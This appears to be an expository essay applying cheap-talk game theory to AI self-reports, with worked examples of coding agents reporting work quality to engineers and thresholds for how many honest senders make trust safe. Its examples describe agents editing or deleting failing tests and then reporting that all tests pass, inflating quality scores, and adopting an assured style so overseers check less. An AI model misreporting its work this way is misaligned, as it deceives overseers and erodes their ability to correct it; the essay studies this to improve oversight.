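# Can an Overseer Learn from AI Self-Reports When Some Senders Are Unreliable?

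## The sender-receiver game and what an AI self-report is

An AI self-report is a statement an AI system makes about its own recent work, confidence in an answer, methods, goals or internal workings. Overseers rely on such statements because the system often has information they lack, and because reading a statement takes far less effort than redoing the work. How much they can learn depends on why the system reports what it does. Economists have studied the same problem since the early 1980s, with lobbyists, consultants and financial advisers in place of AI systems. Their standard tool is the sender-receiver game, in which one player knows something and sends a message about it, and a second player acts on the message.

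Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision, finishes a job and reports that the new code passes all tests. The engineer in charge must either accept the code or check it. The engineer has only this one-sentence report, while the agent had access to everything that happened during the job, including which tests ran, which failed, and whether it edited a failing test to make it pass.

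We can model this as a game in which the state x, a number between 0 and 1, is the quality of the work. The sender (the agent) knows x, and the receiver (the engineer) wants to know it. The sender sends a message m, which literally means "the state is m". The receiver then chooses an action a, the degree to which she relies on the code. At 0 she throws it away, and at 1 she merges it unread. She wants a to equal x, since relying too much lets bugs through and relying too little wastes her time on code that was fine. The sender wants a to be somewhat higher than x, and the gap is its bias, b. If b = 0.1 and the quality is 0.6, the agent does best when the engineer treats the work as 0.7.

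An honest sender reports the state it observes regardless of the consequences, while a strategic sender picks the message that gives it the highest payoff. A naive receiver takes every message literally and sets a = m, while a sophisticated receiver knows how senders behave and infers from each message what the state probably is. Economists call a game that mixes these types a perturbed communication game, and an overseer of AI systems plausibly faces such a mixture. The unperturbed game, which has only strategic senders and sophisticated receivers, comes first because it shows how little information gets through without honest senders or naive receivers.

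### Talk that costs nothing

The agent's sentence "all tests pass" is cheap talk. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, uses that term for games in which the players' payoffs depend on the state and the action but not directly on the message. The agent can write the sentence with the same effort whether or not the tests pass.

A university degree works differently, because in the classic account it is harder for a weak student to earn than for a strong one, so an employer can learn from it even though every applicant wants the job. Verifiable evidence is different again, because only a sender in the right state can produce it. Sobel uses the example of a pianist, who can prove her skill by playing but cannot prove a lack of it, since a listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. The same asymmetry applies to AI systems. An agent that solves a hard task has shown that it can, but failing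 and reporting that the task is beyond it is much weaker evidence that it can't.

Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which nobody learns anything. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which each strategic player does best given what the others do, and beliefs follow from that behaviour. Suppose the engineer ignores the agent's reports and always relies on its code as much as its average quality warrants. The agent then has no reason to let its message depend on quality, and if the message does not depend on quality, the engineer is right to ignore it. This holds even when the two have the same interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of experiments, discusses the philosopher David Lewis's example of Paul Revere and the sexton who signals the British route with lanterns in a belfry. Both men want exactly the same thing,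 yet in one equilibrium the sexton hangs lanterns at random and Revere ignores them.

If the sender prefers a higher action in every state, without limit, babbling is the only possible outcome. Senders in all states pick whichever message brings the highest action, so the message carries no information. An agent that simply wants its code merged, good or bad, has this preference, so its report that "all tests pass" is worthless to a sophisticated engineer. For messages to be informative, the sender's favourite action has to change with the state. For example, an agent whose work has quality 0.6 must prefer that the engineer act as if its quality were 0.7 rather than 1, perhaps because its training also penalised accepted code that later broke.

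Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out this intermediate case, and most later work on the subject perturbs their model. The state lies on a line, both players want a higher action in a higher state, and the sender always wants it higher than the receiver does. They proved that every equilibrium then takes the same form. The sender divides the range of states into a finite number of intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the state is in. Senders within one interval pool: they send the same message, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. The closer the players' interests, the more informative the signalling can be. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one; the theorem itself stands.)

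Precise reports fail because the agent can exaggerate them slightly. If the engineer believed every number, an agent whose work had quality 0.6 would report 0.7. If she learned to subtract 0.1, the agent would add 0.2. Reports are credible only when the possible statements are so coarse that choosing the next higher one would raise the engineer's estimate above what the agent wants.

### A worked example

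In the standard example, every state x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the receiver chooses action a, her loss is (a − x)² and the sender's is (a − x − b)². The receiver minimizes her expected loss by choosing the average state given what she has heard. If the message tells her only that the state lies in a certain interval, that average is the interval's midpoint. Let b = 0.1.

Try two messages, "low" for states below some cut c and "high" for states above it. The receiver answers "low" with c/2 and "high" with (c + 1)/2. A sender exactly at the cut must find the two equally good, because otherwise its neighbours on one side would switch messages. That sender wants c + 0.1, so c + 0.1 has to lie halfway between the two actions:

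c + 0.1 = (2c + 1)/4, which gives c = 0.3.

The actions are therefore 0.15 and 0.65. No sender gains by switching messages. The sender at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions. A sender at 0.2 wants 0.3 and is better off with 0.15, while a sender at 0.5 wants 0.6 and is better off with 0.65.

The receiver's expected loss is the uncertainty that remains after the message. An interval of length L has variance L²/12 and occurs with probability L, so it contributes L³/12, and the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.031. With no information she would choose 0.5 every time and lose 1/12, or 0.083. She would lose nothing if she faced only honest senders, so the 0.031 is her information loss, which even a sophisticated receiver incurs.

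Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, derives the rule for any bias: the next cut equals twice this one, minus the previous one, plus 4b. In other words, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. Three intervals at b = 0.1 would need lengths of L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which already exceed 1. Two intervals fit only while 4b is below 1, so from b = 0.25 on the sender conveys nothing at all. The same rule gives the most informative equilibrium for other values:

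| Bias b | Intervals | Cuts | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Because the intervals widen towards the top, bad news is more precise than good news. At b = 0.1, the message "low" narrows the state to a range of 0.3, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 0.7. An agent's admission that its work is poor therefore gives the engineer more information than its claim that the work is good.

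The conflict of interest also hurts the sender, whose expected loss is the receiver's loss plus b², or 0.041 here. If the sender could commit in advance to telling the truth, its expected loss would be only 0.010. So even the strategic sender would do better by committing to honesty before it sees the state, but once it has seen the state, it gains by shading its report.

The severity of this problem depends on the state being continuous. Wolitzky also considers a case with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of b = 3/16, a sender in state 0 would rather report 1/4, since that misses its ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16, so fully truthful reporting is not an equilibrium. With b below 1/8, reporting the next state up would overshoot the sender's ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, and an equilibrium with fully truthful reports exists. A modest bias that prevents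 fully truthful reporting of a fine-grained quality score may therefore still allow truthful answers to a coarse question such as "did you run the tests?"

### Where words get their meaning

The two messages in the example could be "low" and "high", "0.15" and "0.65", two colours, or even "high" and "low" with the meanings swapped. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) shows that if the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game are permuted, and the receiver reads them according to the permutation, the result is another equilibrium with the same actions in the same states. The same outcome can therefore come from senders who all tell the truth ("my quality is somewhere between 0 and 0.3") or from senders who all lie. In *Noisy talk*, a paper on messages that sometimes arrive garbled, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) remark that honesty is hard to make sense of when messages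 have no meaning from outside the game.

This is an odd feature in a theory of plain-English reports, because an AI system and its overseer share a language. But on Sobel's account, a shared language is not enough. The players must also have accurate expectations about each other's behaviour and use words in the ordinary way, which nothing in a cheap-talk game compels them to do.

Players who speak or listen literally tie messages to their literal meanings. If some senders are honest, the message 0.2 sometimes comes from an agent whose work really is of quality 0.2. Relabelling the messages cannot undo this, because honest senders will still report literally. Naive receivers also tie messages to meanings, because they respond differently to 0.2 and 0.9. This gives a strategic sender a reason to prefer one number over the other, usually the higher one, which leads to inflated reports.

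Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias in the table, but even a small chance that the players are literal affects which equilibrium to expect. In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) gave the sender a small probability of always telling the truth and the receiver a small probability of always believing it, then shrank both towards zero. They considered only behaviour in which a higher state never leads to a lower message and a higher message never leads to a lower action. In the limit, the only equilibria left are those in which a sender in the lowest state would not gain by revealing that state. Babbling at b = 0.1 fails this test. The sender in state 0 wants 0.1 and gets 0.5, a miss of 0.4, but would miss by only 0.1 if the receiver knew the truth and chose 0. The two-interval equilibrium passes because its action of 0.15 misses by only 0.05. In the standard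 example, only the most informative equilibrium ever passes. This is the best available reason to treat the table as a prediction and not merely as an upper limit, though it is not an overwhelming one. Wolitzky points out that nobody has settled whether literal players would rule out the other equilibria without the assumption about higher and lower messages. The result also concerns vanishing shares of honest senders, so it leaves open what happens when they are a third of the population, or most of it.

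### Lies, deceptions and damage

Once words have an accepted meaning, a sender can lie. Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. This definition doesn't depend on the sender's purpose or the audience's reaction. An agent that reports a clean test run while it has two failures on record is lying, even if the engineer no longer reads its reports. Many philosophers also require an intention to deceive. Sobel's definition is more convenient for AI systems because intentions are the hardest thing to establish about them, but it still assumes that the system has something like a belief about the tests.

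A message is deceptive if another message the sender could have sent would have left the receiver closer to the truth. More exactly, the receiver's beliefs after the deceptive message are a mixture of the beliefs the other message would have produced and beliefs that assign the true state zero probability. A message does damage if another would have led the receiver to a better action.

Lying and deception can occur separately. If every agent adds 0.1 to its score and the engineer knows this and subtracts 0.1, the reported scores are all lies, but none of them deceives her. Conversely, an agent that deletes two failing tests and then reports that all remaining tests pass has not lied, but a fuller report would have served the engineer better.

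Even a perfectly sophisticated receiver can be deceived. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are sound. The agent reports all of these as sound, admits to 60% of the faulty ones, and reports the other 40% as sound. Out of 100 jobs, the engineer hears "sound" 70 times, and 50 of those reports are true. If she knows the pattern, she gives each such report a 71% probability of being true, which is accurate over many jobs. Each of the 20 false reports still deceives her, because the agent could have admitted the fault and she would have believed it.

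In the partition example, a true message can still increase the receiver's error. A sender at 0.35 truthfully sends "high", so the receiver chooses 0.65 and misses by 0.30. If it had sent "low", she would have chosen 0.15 and missed by only 0.20. In every state between 0.3 and 0.4, "high" is true but leads to a larger miss than "low" would. Sending "high" is not a lie, and it is not deception by the formal definition either, because "low" would have led her to rule out the true state. She knows that "high" leads to the larger miss one time in ten, but her only defence is to ignore the messages altogether, which would make her average error larger.

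For a naive receiver most of these distinctions collapse. Every lie leaves her certain of something false.

### How well AI self-reports fit the model

The sender-receiver game fits AI self-reports well, because the system has information the overseer lacks, sending a message takes it almost no effort, the overseer acts on what it says, and their interests partly overlap. How closely a report resembles cheap talk depends on what it is about. The engineer can check a claim about work ("all tests pass") by running the tests herself, and a claim about conduct ("I did not edit the tests") if somebody has kept complete logs. She cannot verify a single statement of confidence such as "I am 90% sure", but she can compare a few hundred of them with how often the system was right. Reports on aims ("I have no goal beyond this task") can be tested only indirectly, from behaviour across many situations,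 and there is no agreed test for reports on inner states. The bleak results above therefore apply most strongly to reports on aims and inner states, and apply to claims about work only if the engineer does not check them.

Treating a report as a single number probably understates how much an overseer can learn from it. Wolitzky describes an example from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller with two goods wants a sale but does not care which good the buyer takes. The seller cannot credibly praise either good on its own, but can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, an agent that wants its work accepted may have no reason to misreport which of two modules is weaker. However, the result depends on the sender being indifferent between the two statements, and a slight preference for one good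 may be enough to overturn it.

The term "payoff" is harder to apply to an AI system. A human adviser pursues interests, whereas an AI system has dispositions produced by training. Saying that it has a bias of 0.1 is shorthand for saying that training rewarded certain kinds of reports and the system now behaves roughly as a sender with that bias would. It may do so without calculating anything. The formal results depend only on behaviour, so the shorthand is harmless up to a point. But the standard model also assumes that both players know the bias, b, and an overseer usually does not. The value of b may also differ between a routine bug fix and a question about the system's own aims. And if training penalised statements for being false, the system's reports are not strictly cheap talk.

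The theory treats h, the share of honest senders, as a fact about a population from which each receiver meets one member. But a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same dispositions. Suppose h = 0.9 and an overseer reads 100 reports. If they come from 100 independent senders, about ten of those senders are strategic, and rarely more than twenty. If they come from 100 copies of one model, there is a 0.9 probability that none are strategic and a 0.1 probability that all are. The expected number of strategic senders is ten in both cases, so average losses are the same. With copies, however, all the senders are much more likely to be strategic at once, and a second report from another copy adds little. For a single model, h is better read as the overseer's degree of belief that the model is honest, or as the share of situations in which it is.

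The model also assumes that the sender observes the state. A coding agent may be wrong about its own code, and a language model may have no reliable access to its own confidence or aims. If so, the language model is an uninformed sender, and its false report is a mistake rather than a lie. A sophisticated receiver who subtracts a known bias from such a report is correcting for the sender's incentive to mislead, but the error comes from the sender's lack of information.

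## Naive receivers and inflated reports

Many real receivers take reports at face value, unlike the engineer in the worked example. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, studied how traders on the New York Stock Exchange respond to security analysts, whose recommendations lean towards "buy". Large traders, mostly institutions, showed no unusual reaction to a "buy" and sold on a "hold", while small traders bought on a "buy" and did nothing on a "hold". Large traders also discounted praise more heavily from analysts affiliated with the bank that sold the company's shares. Small traders made no such distinction, and their portfolios earned abnormally low returns.

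*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds this mixture of receivers to the sender-receiver game. Every sender is strategic. A share q of receivers is naive and the rest are sophisticated, and the sender knows q but not which kind of receiver it faces. The paper also removes the upper limit on the state, which matters a great deal. Its receivers are people. According to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers are still studying whether language models share human habits in reading messages.

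### Why credulity makes talk costly

A naive engineer sets a = m, so every 0.1 the agent adds to its report raises her reliance on the code by 0.1, regardless of how the sophisticated engineers interpret the report.

This can take her further than the agent wants. With a bias of 0.1, the agent wants work of quality 0.6 treated as 0.7. An engineer who reads "0.9" and believes it will rely on the code too much even for the agent's purposes. Exaggeration therefore has a price, which the agent pays whenever the engineer turns out to be naive, and the game is no longer cheap talk. (A direct penalty for lying has a similar effect, and an overseer can sometimes impose one.)

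Kartik and colleagues point out that no receiver actually has to be naive for this effect to arise, as long as the sender believes, perhaps wrongly, that the receiver might be. A sophisticated engineer therefore gains if the agent thinks she is gullible. For an AI system, "believes" is again shorthand. The effect probably depends on how credulous the people or programs were that rewarded its reports during training, and the engineer now reading them may be quite different.

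### The inflation rule

Write s(m) for the action that a sophisticated receiver chooses after message m. With squared losses, the sender's expected loss is

(1 − q)(s(m) − x − b)² + q(m − x − b)².

Guess that the sender adds the same amount k, the inflation, to every state, and then look for a k that it would not want to change. A sophisticated receiver who knows k subtracts it, so s(m) = m − k. Put this into the loss, differentiate with respect to m and set the result to zero:

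(1 − q)(m − k − x − b) + q(m − x − b) = 0.

The sender is content with the message m = x + k only if the equation holds there, which requires

−(1 − q)b + q(k − b) = 0, or k = b/q.

So the sender reports x + b/q. Sophisticated receivers subtract b/q and learn the state exactly, while naive receivers act on a number that is too high by b/q.

The same condition makes the average action across both kinds of receiver equal to the sender's ideal of x + b. Since sophisticated receivers choose x, the naive ones must choose actions far enough from x to shift the average by b. The fewer naive receivers there are, the further from x each one's action must be.

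If b = 0.1 and q = 0.5, an agent whose work has quality 0.6 wants the engineer to choose 0.7 and reports 0.8. Half the time the engineer is naive and chooses 0.8, and half the time she is sophisticated and chooses 0.6. Both choices are 0.1 away from what the agent wants, so its expected loss is 0.01. If it reported 0.85, it would do better with sophisticated engineers but worse with naive ones, and its expected loss would rise to 0.0125. Reporting 0.75 would give the same expected loss. Reporting the true quality, 0.6, would raise the expected loss to 0.05, because a sophisticated engineer would still subtract 0.2 and choose 0.4.

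This result reverses the one for purely strategic players. There, a bias of 0.1 destroyed most of the detail in the reports, and the receiver was right on average. Here the reports keep all the detail, and some receivers are wrong every time. The information loss is zero, and everything that receivers lose is credulity loss, the extra loss that a naive receiver suffers by taking the report literally. For b = 0.1:

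| Naive share q | Report at quality 0.6 | Naive receiver's loss | Average receiver loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A naive receiver errs by b/q and loses the square of that, (b/q)². Since a share q of receivers is naive, the average loss is b²/q, which rises as naive receivers become rarer. The average error, before squaring, is b at every q. When fewer receivers are naive, the same total error falls on fewer people, and squaring counts one error of 1.0 as ten times worse than ten errors of 0.1. That may well be right for code, since merging one badly broken module unread can do more damage than ten slightly hasty reviews. If harm is instead proportional to error, the naive share doesn't change the average harm, only who bears it.

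Receivers who are only half naive fare no better if the sender knows how much they discount its reports. Kartik and colleagues allow for such receivers, who know that senders exaggerate but do not work out by how much. Suppose the naive engineers subtract 0.05 from every report. The agent then adds b/q + 0.05, and the engineers end up exactly as far from the truth as before.

The sender's loss depends on whether its reward is tied to one receiver's response or to the average response of many. The table applies to a sender that faces one receiver who may be naive, such as a coding agent reporting to one engineer. A stock analyst cares instead about the market's average response. She inflates by the same rule, but because the average response equals x + b in every state, she gets exactly what she wants whenever q is above zero. Kartik and colleagues use this to explain why regulators might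 have to force banks to separate research from investment banking. Bias also hurts a bank whose investors are all sophisticated, so the bank would separate the two voluntarily, but it has no such motive when some investors are naive. A developer whose product is judged by the average impression its reports make on thousands of customers may be in a similar position.

### A scale with a top

The last row of the table contains a report of 1.6 for work of quality 0.6. Such a report makes sense for a share-price forecast but not for a score between 0 and 1. The argument fails without such reports because sophisticated receivers can learn the state only if naive ones would overshoot the sender's ideal, and near the top of a scale, reports can't go high enough to make them overshoot.

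Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, analyzed a scale with a maximum. Every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely, as in the first worked example, and naive receivers believe any report up to 1 but nothing higher. In the equilibrium they construct, senders whose state x is below a threshold report x + b/q, as before, and reveal the state. If more than a quarter of receivers are naive, senders above the threshold pool by all reporting 1. With fewer naive receivers, they split into two or more pools, each with its own message very close to 1.

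At b = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.76. An agent at the threshold that follows the inflation rule reports 0.96, and both naive and sophisticated engineers make choices that miss the agent's ideal of 0.86 by 0.10. If it reports 1 instead, naive engineers choose 1 and miss by 0.14. Sophisticated engineers know only that the quality lies between 0.76 and 1, so they choose 0.88 and miss by 0.02. The expected loss is 0.01 either way. Just above 0.76, the agent prefers to join the pool by reporting 1, even though it could send a lower number that is inflated but reveals the quality.

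In general the threshold is 1 − bK, where K depends only on the naive share and falls as that share grows. It is 1 when everyone is naive, 2.4 at q = 0.5 and 4 at q = 0.25. The revealing range therefore grows with the naive share and shrinks with the bias. These are the losses at b = 0.1, with the two-interval equilibrium of the original game in the last row:

| Naive share q | Reports reveal the state up to | Sophisticated loss | Naive loss | Average loss |
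|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| 0 | nowhere | 0.031 | – | 0.031 |

Sophisticated receivers benefit from the presence of naive ones. When half the audience is naive, sophisticated receivers lose 0.001 instead of 0.031, because the agent cannot exaggerate further to them without overshooting with the naive receivers. This harms the naive receivers, who at q = 0.25 lose 0.117, more than the 0.083 they would lose if they never read a report.

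An audience of only naive receivers does better than one of only sophisticated receivers. Engineers who believe every report in effect let the agent decide, as if it could merge its own code. The agent then picks x + 0.1, or 1 if that is out of range, and a steady error of 0.1 does less harm than the coarse messages that sophisticated engineers get. The comparison holds because the agent's aims are close to the engineer's. If the agent wanted everything merged, letting it decide would have very bad results.

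None of this extends to very small naive shares when the bias is 0.1. At q = 0.1, the agent would have to inflate its reports by 1, the length of the whole scale, so there is no range of states it could reveal this way.

### Does teaching receivers backfire?

Ottaviani and Squintani conclude from the shrinking range that educating naive receivers about the sender's motives can make reports less informative.

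Suppose 100 engineers read an agent's reports, 50 of them naive, and a training course makes 25 of those sophisticated. The naive share q falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The loss for the 25 who took the course drops from 0.035 to 0.005. The 50 who were already sophisticated do slightly worse, with their loss rising from 0.001 to 0.005, because the agent now reveals less. The 25 who are still naive face twice the inflation, and their loss rises from 0.035 to 0.117. The average loss across all 100 rises from 0.018 to 0.033. Most of the damage falls on those who are still naive, and the lost information accounts for the smaller part. If the course had reached everyone, the average loss would be 0.031. The formerly naive half would be slightly better off than at the start, and the other half much worse off.

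The arithmetic assumes that the sender notices the course and adjusts. An analyst who watches the market might do that, but an AI system whose reporting habits come from training will not start inflating more because some engineers have learned to discount its reports. In the meantime, those engineers benefit without harming anyone else. Inflation would increase later if developers train the next version on the reactions of a more sceptical audience and larger exaggerations earn the reward.

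The course also has to teach receivers exactly how much reports are inflated, and ordinary warnings may fall well short of that. IR Impact's *Legal disclaimers make inaccurate company statements more palatable to investors, finds study* (2018) describes an experiment in which some non-professional investors read a company's press release alone and others read it with a 120-word disclaimer about its forward-looking statements. The disclaimer made readers less enthusiastic about future results, but both groups valued the company very similarly. Receivers like these still act naively, so a warning of this kind would neither help them nor give the sender a reason to inflate more.

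The claim about information also depends on the top of the scale. Ottaviani and Squintani concede that if naive receivers believed reports above 1, an equilibrium that reveals every state would exist, even though no state is above 1. Education would then not harm sophisticated receivers, but higher inflation would still harm the remaining naive ones. This matters for AI self-reports because the choice of format partly determines the top of the scale. A score out of ten has a hard limit, and "all tests pass" is already at the limit. Free prose leaves more room for superlatives, though surely not unlimited room.

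A more technical weakness is that the model relies on an implausible assumption about how sophisticated receivers interpret reports that no agent is supposed to send. At q = 0.5 even the worst agent reports 0.2, so a report of 0.1 never occurs. If it did, a sensible engineer would take it as a sign of bad work. But if sophisticated engineers reasoned this way, an agent with worthless code would report 0.1. Naive engineers would then choose 0.1, which is exactly what the agent wants, sophisticated ones would choose 0, and the agent's expected loss would fall from 0.01 to 0.005. To rule this out, Ottaviani and Squintani assume that sophisticated engineers treat any report below 0.2 as proof of perfect work.

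The flaw can probably be repaired. For a scale with a lower bound but no upper bound, Kartik and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists in which the lowest sender inflates its report by only b, and inflation rises towards b/q as quality increases. At b = 0.1 and q = 0.5, inflation starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.19 by a quality of 0.14. A similar equilibrium on a scale with both bounds should change the reports near the bottom and leave most of the range where reports reveal quality unchanged.

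It is less clear that players would reach this equilibrium. Ottaviani and Squintani prove that every partition from the original game survives when the naive share is small enough. The agent then says "0.15" or "0.65", the action it wants sophisticated engineers to take, and naive engineers take the same action because they believe the number literally. They suffer no credulity loss, and educating them changes nothing. This outcome also requires odd beliefs, since a sophisticated engineer who hears 0.70 instead of the expected 0.65 has to respond by relying on the code slightly *less*. Ottaviani and Squintani fairly call such beliefs somewhat implausible, but their own equilibrium requires stranger ones at the bottom of the scale.

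Teaching receivers about the subject is different from teaching them about the sender. In *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, Ishida and Shimizu (2012) analyse cheap talk with a receiver who already knows something about the state. They find a case in which her knowledge leads the sender to convey more, whereas earlier work had suggested it would lead the sender to convey less. An engineer who knows the code base well may therefore get better reports from agents, even if one who knows only that agents exaggerate does not.

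When senders adapt, teaching some receivers to discount reports shifts the harm onto the rest. A developer who wants to protect all receivers does better to reduce the bias, b. In the example with q = 0.5, reducing b from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.76 to 0.88, cuts the average loss from 0.018 to 0.005, and benefits both kinds of receiver.

### When the sender can buy credulity

So far the share of naive receivers has been fixed, but senders can also try to raise it. In the working paper *Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers*, Zhou (2022) lets the sender choose this share, q, at a cost. The cost is zero at q = 0, rises ever more steeply, and becomes prohibitive before q reaches 1. Zhou has in mind advertisers, who pay for techniques that make consumers less wary. An AI system that had learned to write in a warm, assured style because readers then check its reports less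 would be doing much the same.

In the fully revealing equilibrium, the sender loses b²(1/q − 1). A more credulous audience reduces this loss, so the sender has a reason to pay to make its audience more credulous, until a further increase would cost more than it saves.

If receivers can see what the sender has spent, full revelation is possible on a scale without a top. Sophisticated receivers know the share of naive receivers, q, and how far the sender can inflate its report before naive receivers overshoot, so they subtract b/q. By visibly paying for a naive audience, the sender commits itself to a predictable amount of inflation. Paying must be worthwhile even in the lowest state, where a sender that spends nothing leads receivers to conclude that the state is 0 and loses b². The loss from inflation plus the money spent therefore must not exceed b². At q = 0.5, the loss from inflation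 alone is b², which leaves nothing to spend, so more than half the audience has to be naive. With b = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the loss from inflation is 0.0025 and the sender can spend up to 0.0075.

If the spending is hidden, sophisticated receivers still expect a partly naive audience and subtract the usual amount from the sender's message. The sender can then secretly spend nothing on making receivers credulous and send the message that belongs to the state x + b. Every receiver is now sophisticated and chooses x + b, which is the sender's ideal outcome. Naive receivers were useful to the sender only because the others knew about them. Once the others rely on that knowledge, naive receivers hurt the sender because they overshoot. Sophisticated receivers can foresee this move, so full revelation breaks down. If the scale has a maximum and the bias is small, the revealing range disappears as well,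 although partitions can survive, and in those the sender spends nothing.

Zhou concludes that attempts to deceive can help communication if their targets are aware of them. This depends heavily on the assumption that no receivers are naive until someone spends resources to make them so. If some engineers are credulous whatever the agent does, the agent cannot secretly reduce their number to zero, and an equilibrium in which inflated reports reveal the state can survive with only those engineers credulous. Zhou also admits that the beliefs supporting the equilibria on a scale with a maximum are not fully convincing, for the same reason as in Ottaviani and Squintani's model.

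Visibility still matters, because a sophisticated overseer needs to know q to choose the right discount. Suppose b = 0.1 and the agent adds 0.2 to its reports because half its audience is naive. An engineer who thinks the whole audience is naive subtracts only 0.1 and relies on every piece of work 0.1 too much. One who thinks a quarter of it is naive subtracts 0.4 and relies on the work 0.2 too little. Both engineers discount the reports but still misjudge the quality of the work, which a colleague who knew q could recover exactly.

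## How many honest senders make trust safe

An engineer who knows that every agent adds 0.2 to its score can subtract 0.2, but she can't adjust "my work is correct" this way because it contains no number. She can only act on the statement or ignore it, and the right choice depends on how many of the agents would have admitted a fault.

Suppose a share h of senders are honest. The rest are strategic and want their work accepted whatever its quality. They always say yes, which is their best policy as long as a yes never makes the engineer less likely to accept. The outcome is similar in the graded version of the game. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) makes the same assumption about higher and lower messages as Chen and colleagues, and finds that a sender with an upward bias ends up using only the highest messages.

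In this section's example, 60% of work is correct, whoever did it. The engineer's payoff is 1 for accepting correct work, -4 for accepting faulty work, and 0 for rejecting work.

### What a yes is worth

Take 100 jobs and let h = 0.8. The 60 correct jobs all produce a yes. Honest senders did 32 of the 40 faulty jobs and admit the fault, while strategic senders did the other 8 and claim that the work is correct. The engineer hears "yes" 68 times, and 60 of those reports are true, or 88%. If p is the share of correct work, the general formula is

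P(correct | yes) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − h)).

The overseer can fully trust a "no" without knowing h, because only honest senders say it, and only when the work is faulty.

A yes is worth acting on if the work has at least a 0.8 probability of being correct, because one faulty job loses as much as four correct jobs gain. Of the 68 jobs that get a yes, 88% are correct. By accepting them all, the engineer gains 60 and loses 32, a net gain of 28, or 0.28 per job across all 100 jobs. A naive engineer accepts them because she believes the reports and a sophisticated one because she has worked out the odds, so both get 0.28.

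With h = 0.5, strategic senders did 20 of the faulty jobs. The engineer hears "yes" 80 times, and 60 of those reports are true. That is 75%, below the required 80%, so a naive engineer who accepts all 80 jobs gains 60 and loses 80, or −0.2 per job. Without reports she would reject every job and get 0, because accepting them all loses 1 per job, so the reports make her worse off. A sophisticated engineer ignores them and gets 0.

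The payoff from trust is easy to split between the two types of sender. An honest sender is worth 0.6 per job to an engineer who trusts it, because she accepts its correct work and nothing else. A strategic sender costs her 1 per job, because she accepts everything it does. Her average payoff is

0.6h − (1 − h) = 1.6h − 1,

which is zero at h = 0.625. Above that share, naive and sophisticated engineers behave identically. Below it, only the naive ones go on accepting.

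### Stakes and base rates

Let G be the gain from accepting correct work and L the loss from accepting faulty work. Believing every yes is at least as good as rejecting everything when Gp ≥ L(1 − p)(1 − h), so the honesty threshold is

h* = 1 − (G/L) × p/(1 − p).

The term after the minus sign is the largest share of strategic senders that a trusting receiver can afford. In the example it is 37.5%. Doubling the cost of a faulty job halves it. With G = 1, the thresholds are:

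| Cost of accepting faulty work | 30% of work correct | 60% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | none | none |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.625 | none |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.91 |

"None" means that the engineer would accept the work without any report, so believing a yes can't hurt her. Honest senders still help her in those cases by warning her of faults. If 90% of the work is correct and she loses 4 by accepting faulty work, she earns 0.5 per job by accepting everything and 0.5 + 0.4h by rejecting only what the sender admits is faulty.

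If the stakes stay the same, a smaller share of senders therefore needs to be honest when agents are more competent. But if an agent improves from 60% to 90% correct and its developer then moves it to work where the loss from a fault is 100 instead of 4, the required share rises from 0.625 to 0.91.

### Two kinds of loss

Information loss is the payoff a receiver would get from honest senders alone minus the payoff a sophisticated receiver gets from the actual mixture. Credulity loss is the sophisticated receiver's payoff minus a naive receiver's. With only honest senders, the engineer would accept the 60% of work that is correct and get a payoff of 0.6.

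| Honest share h | Yeses that are true | Sophisticated payoff | Naive payoff | Information loss | Credulity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 60% | 0 | −1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The naive engineer's total loss is 1.6(1 − h), so it grows steadily with the share of strategic senders. A sophisticated engineer loses the same amount until her loss reaches 0.6. Beyond that point she stops listening, and her loss stays at 0.6.

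At h = 0.8, sophisticated receivers do no better than naive ones. They did better under the inflation rule on an open-ended scale, where they lost nothing and naive receivers bore the whole loss. The result at h = 0.8 depends on the decision being all-or-nothing. An engineer who could spend an extra hour reviewing doubtful work would want to know whether a yes is 88% or 100% reliable.

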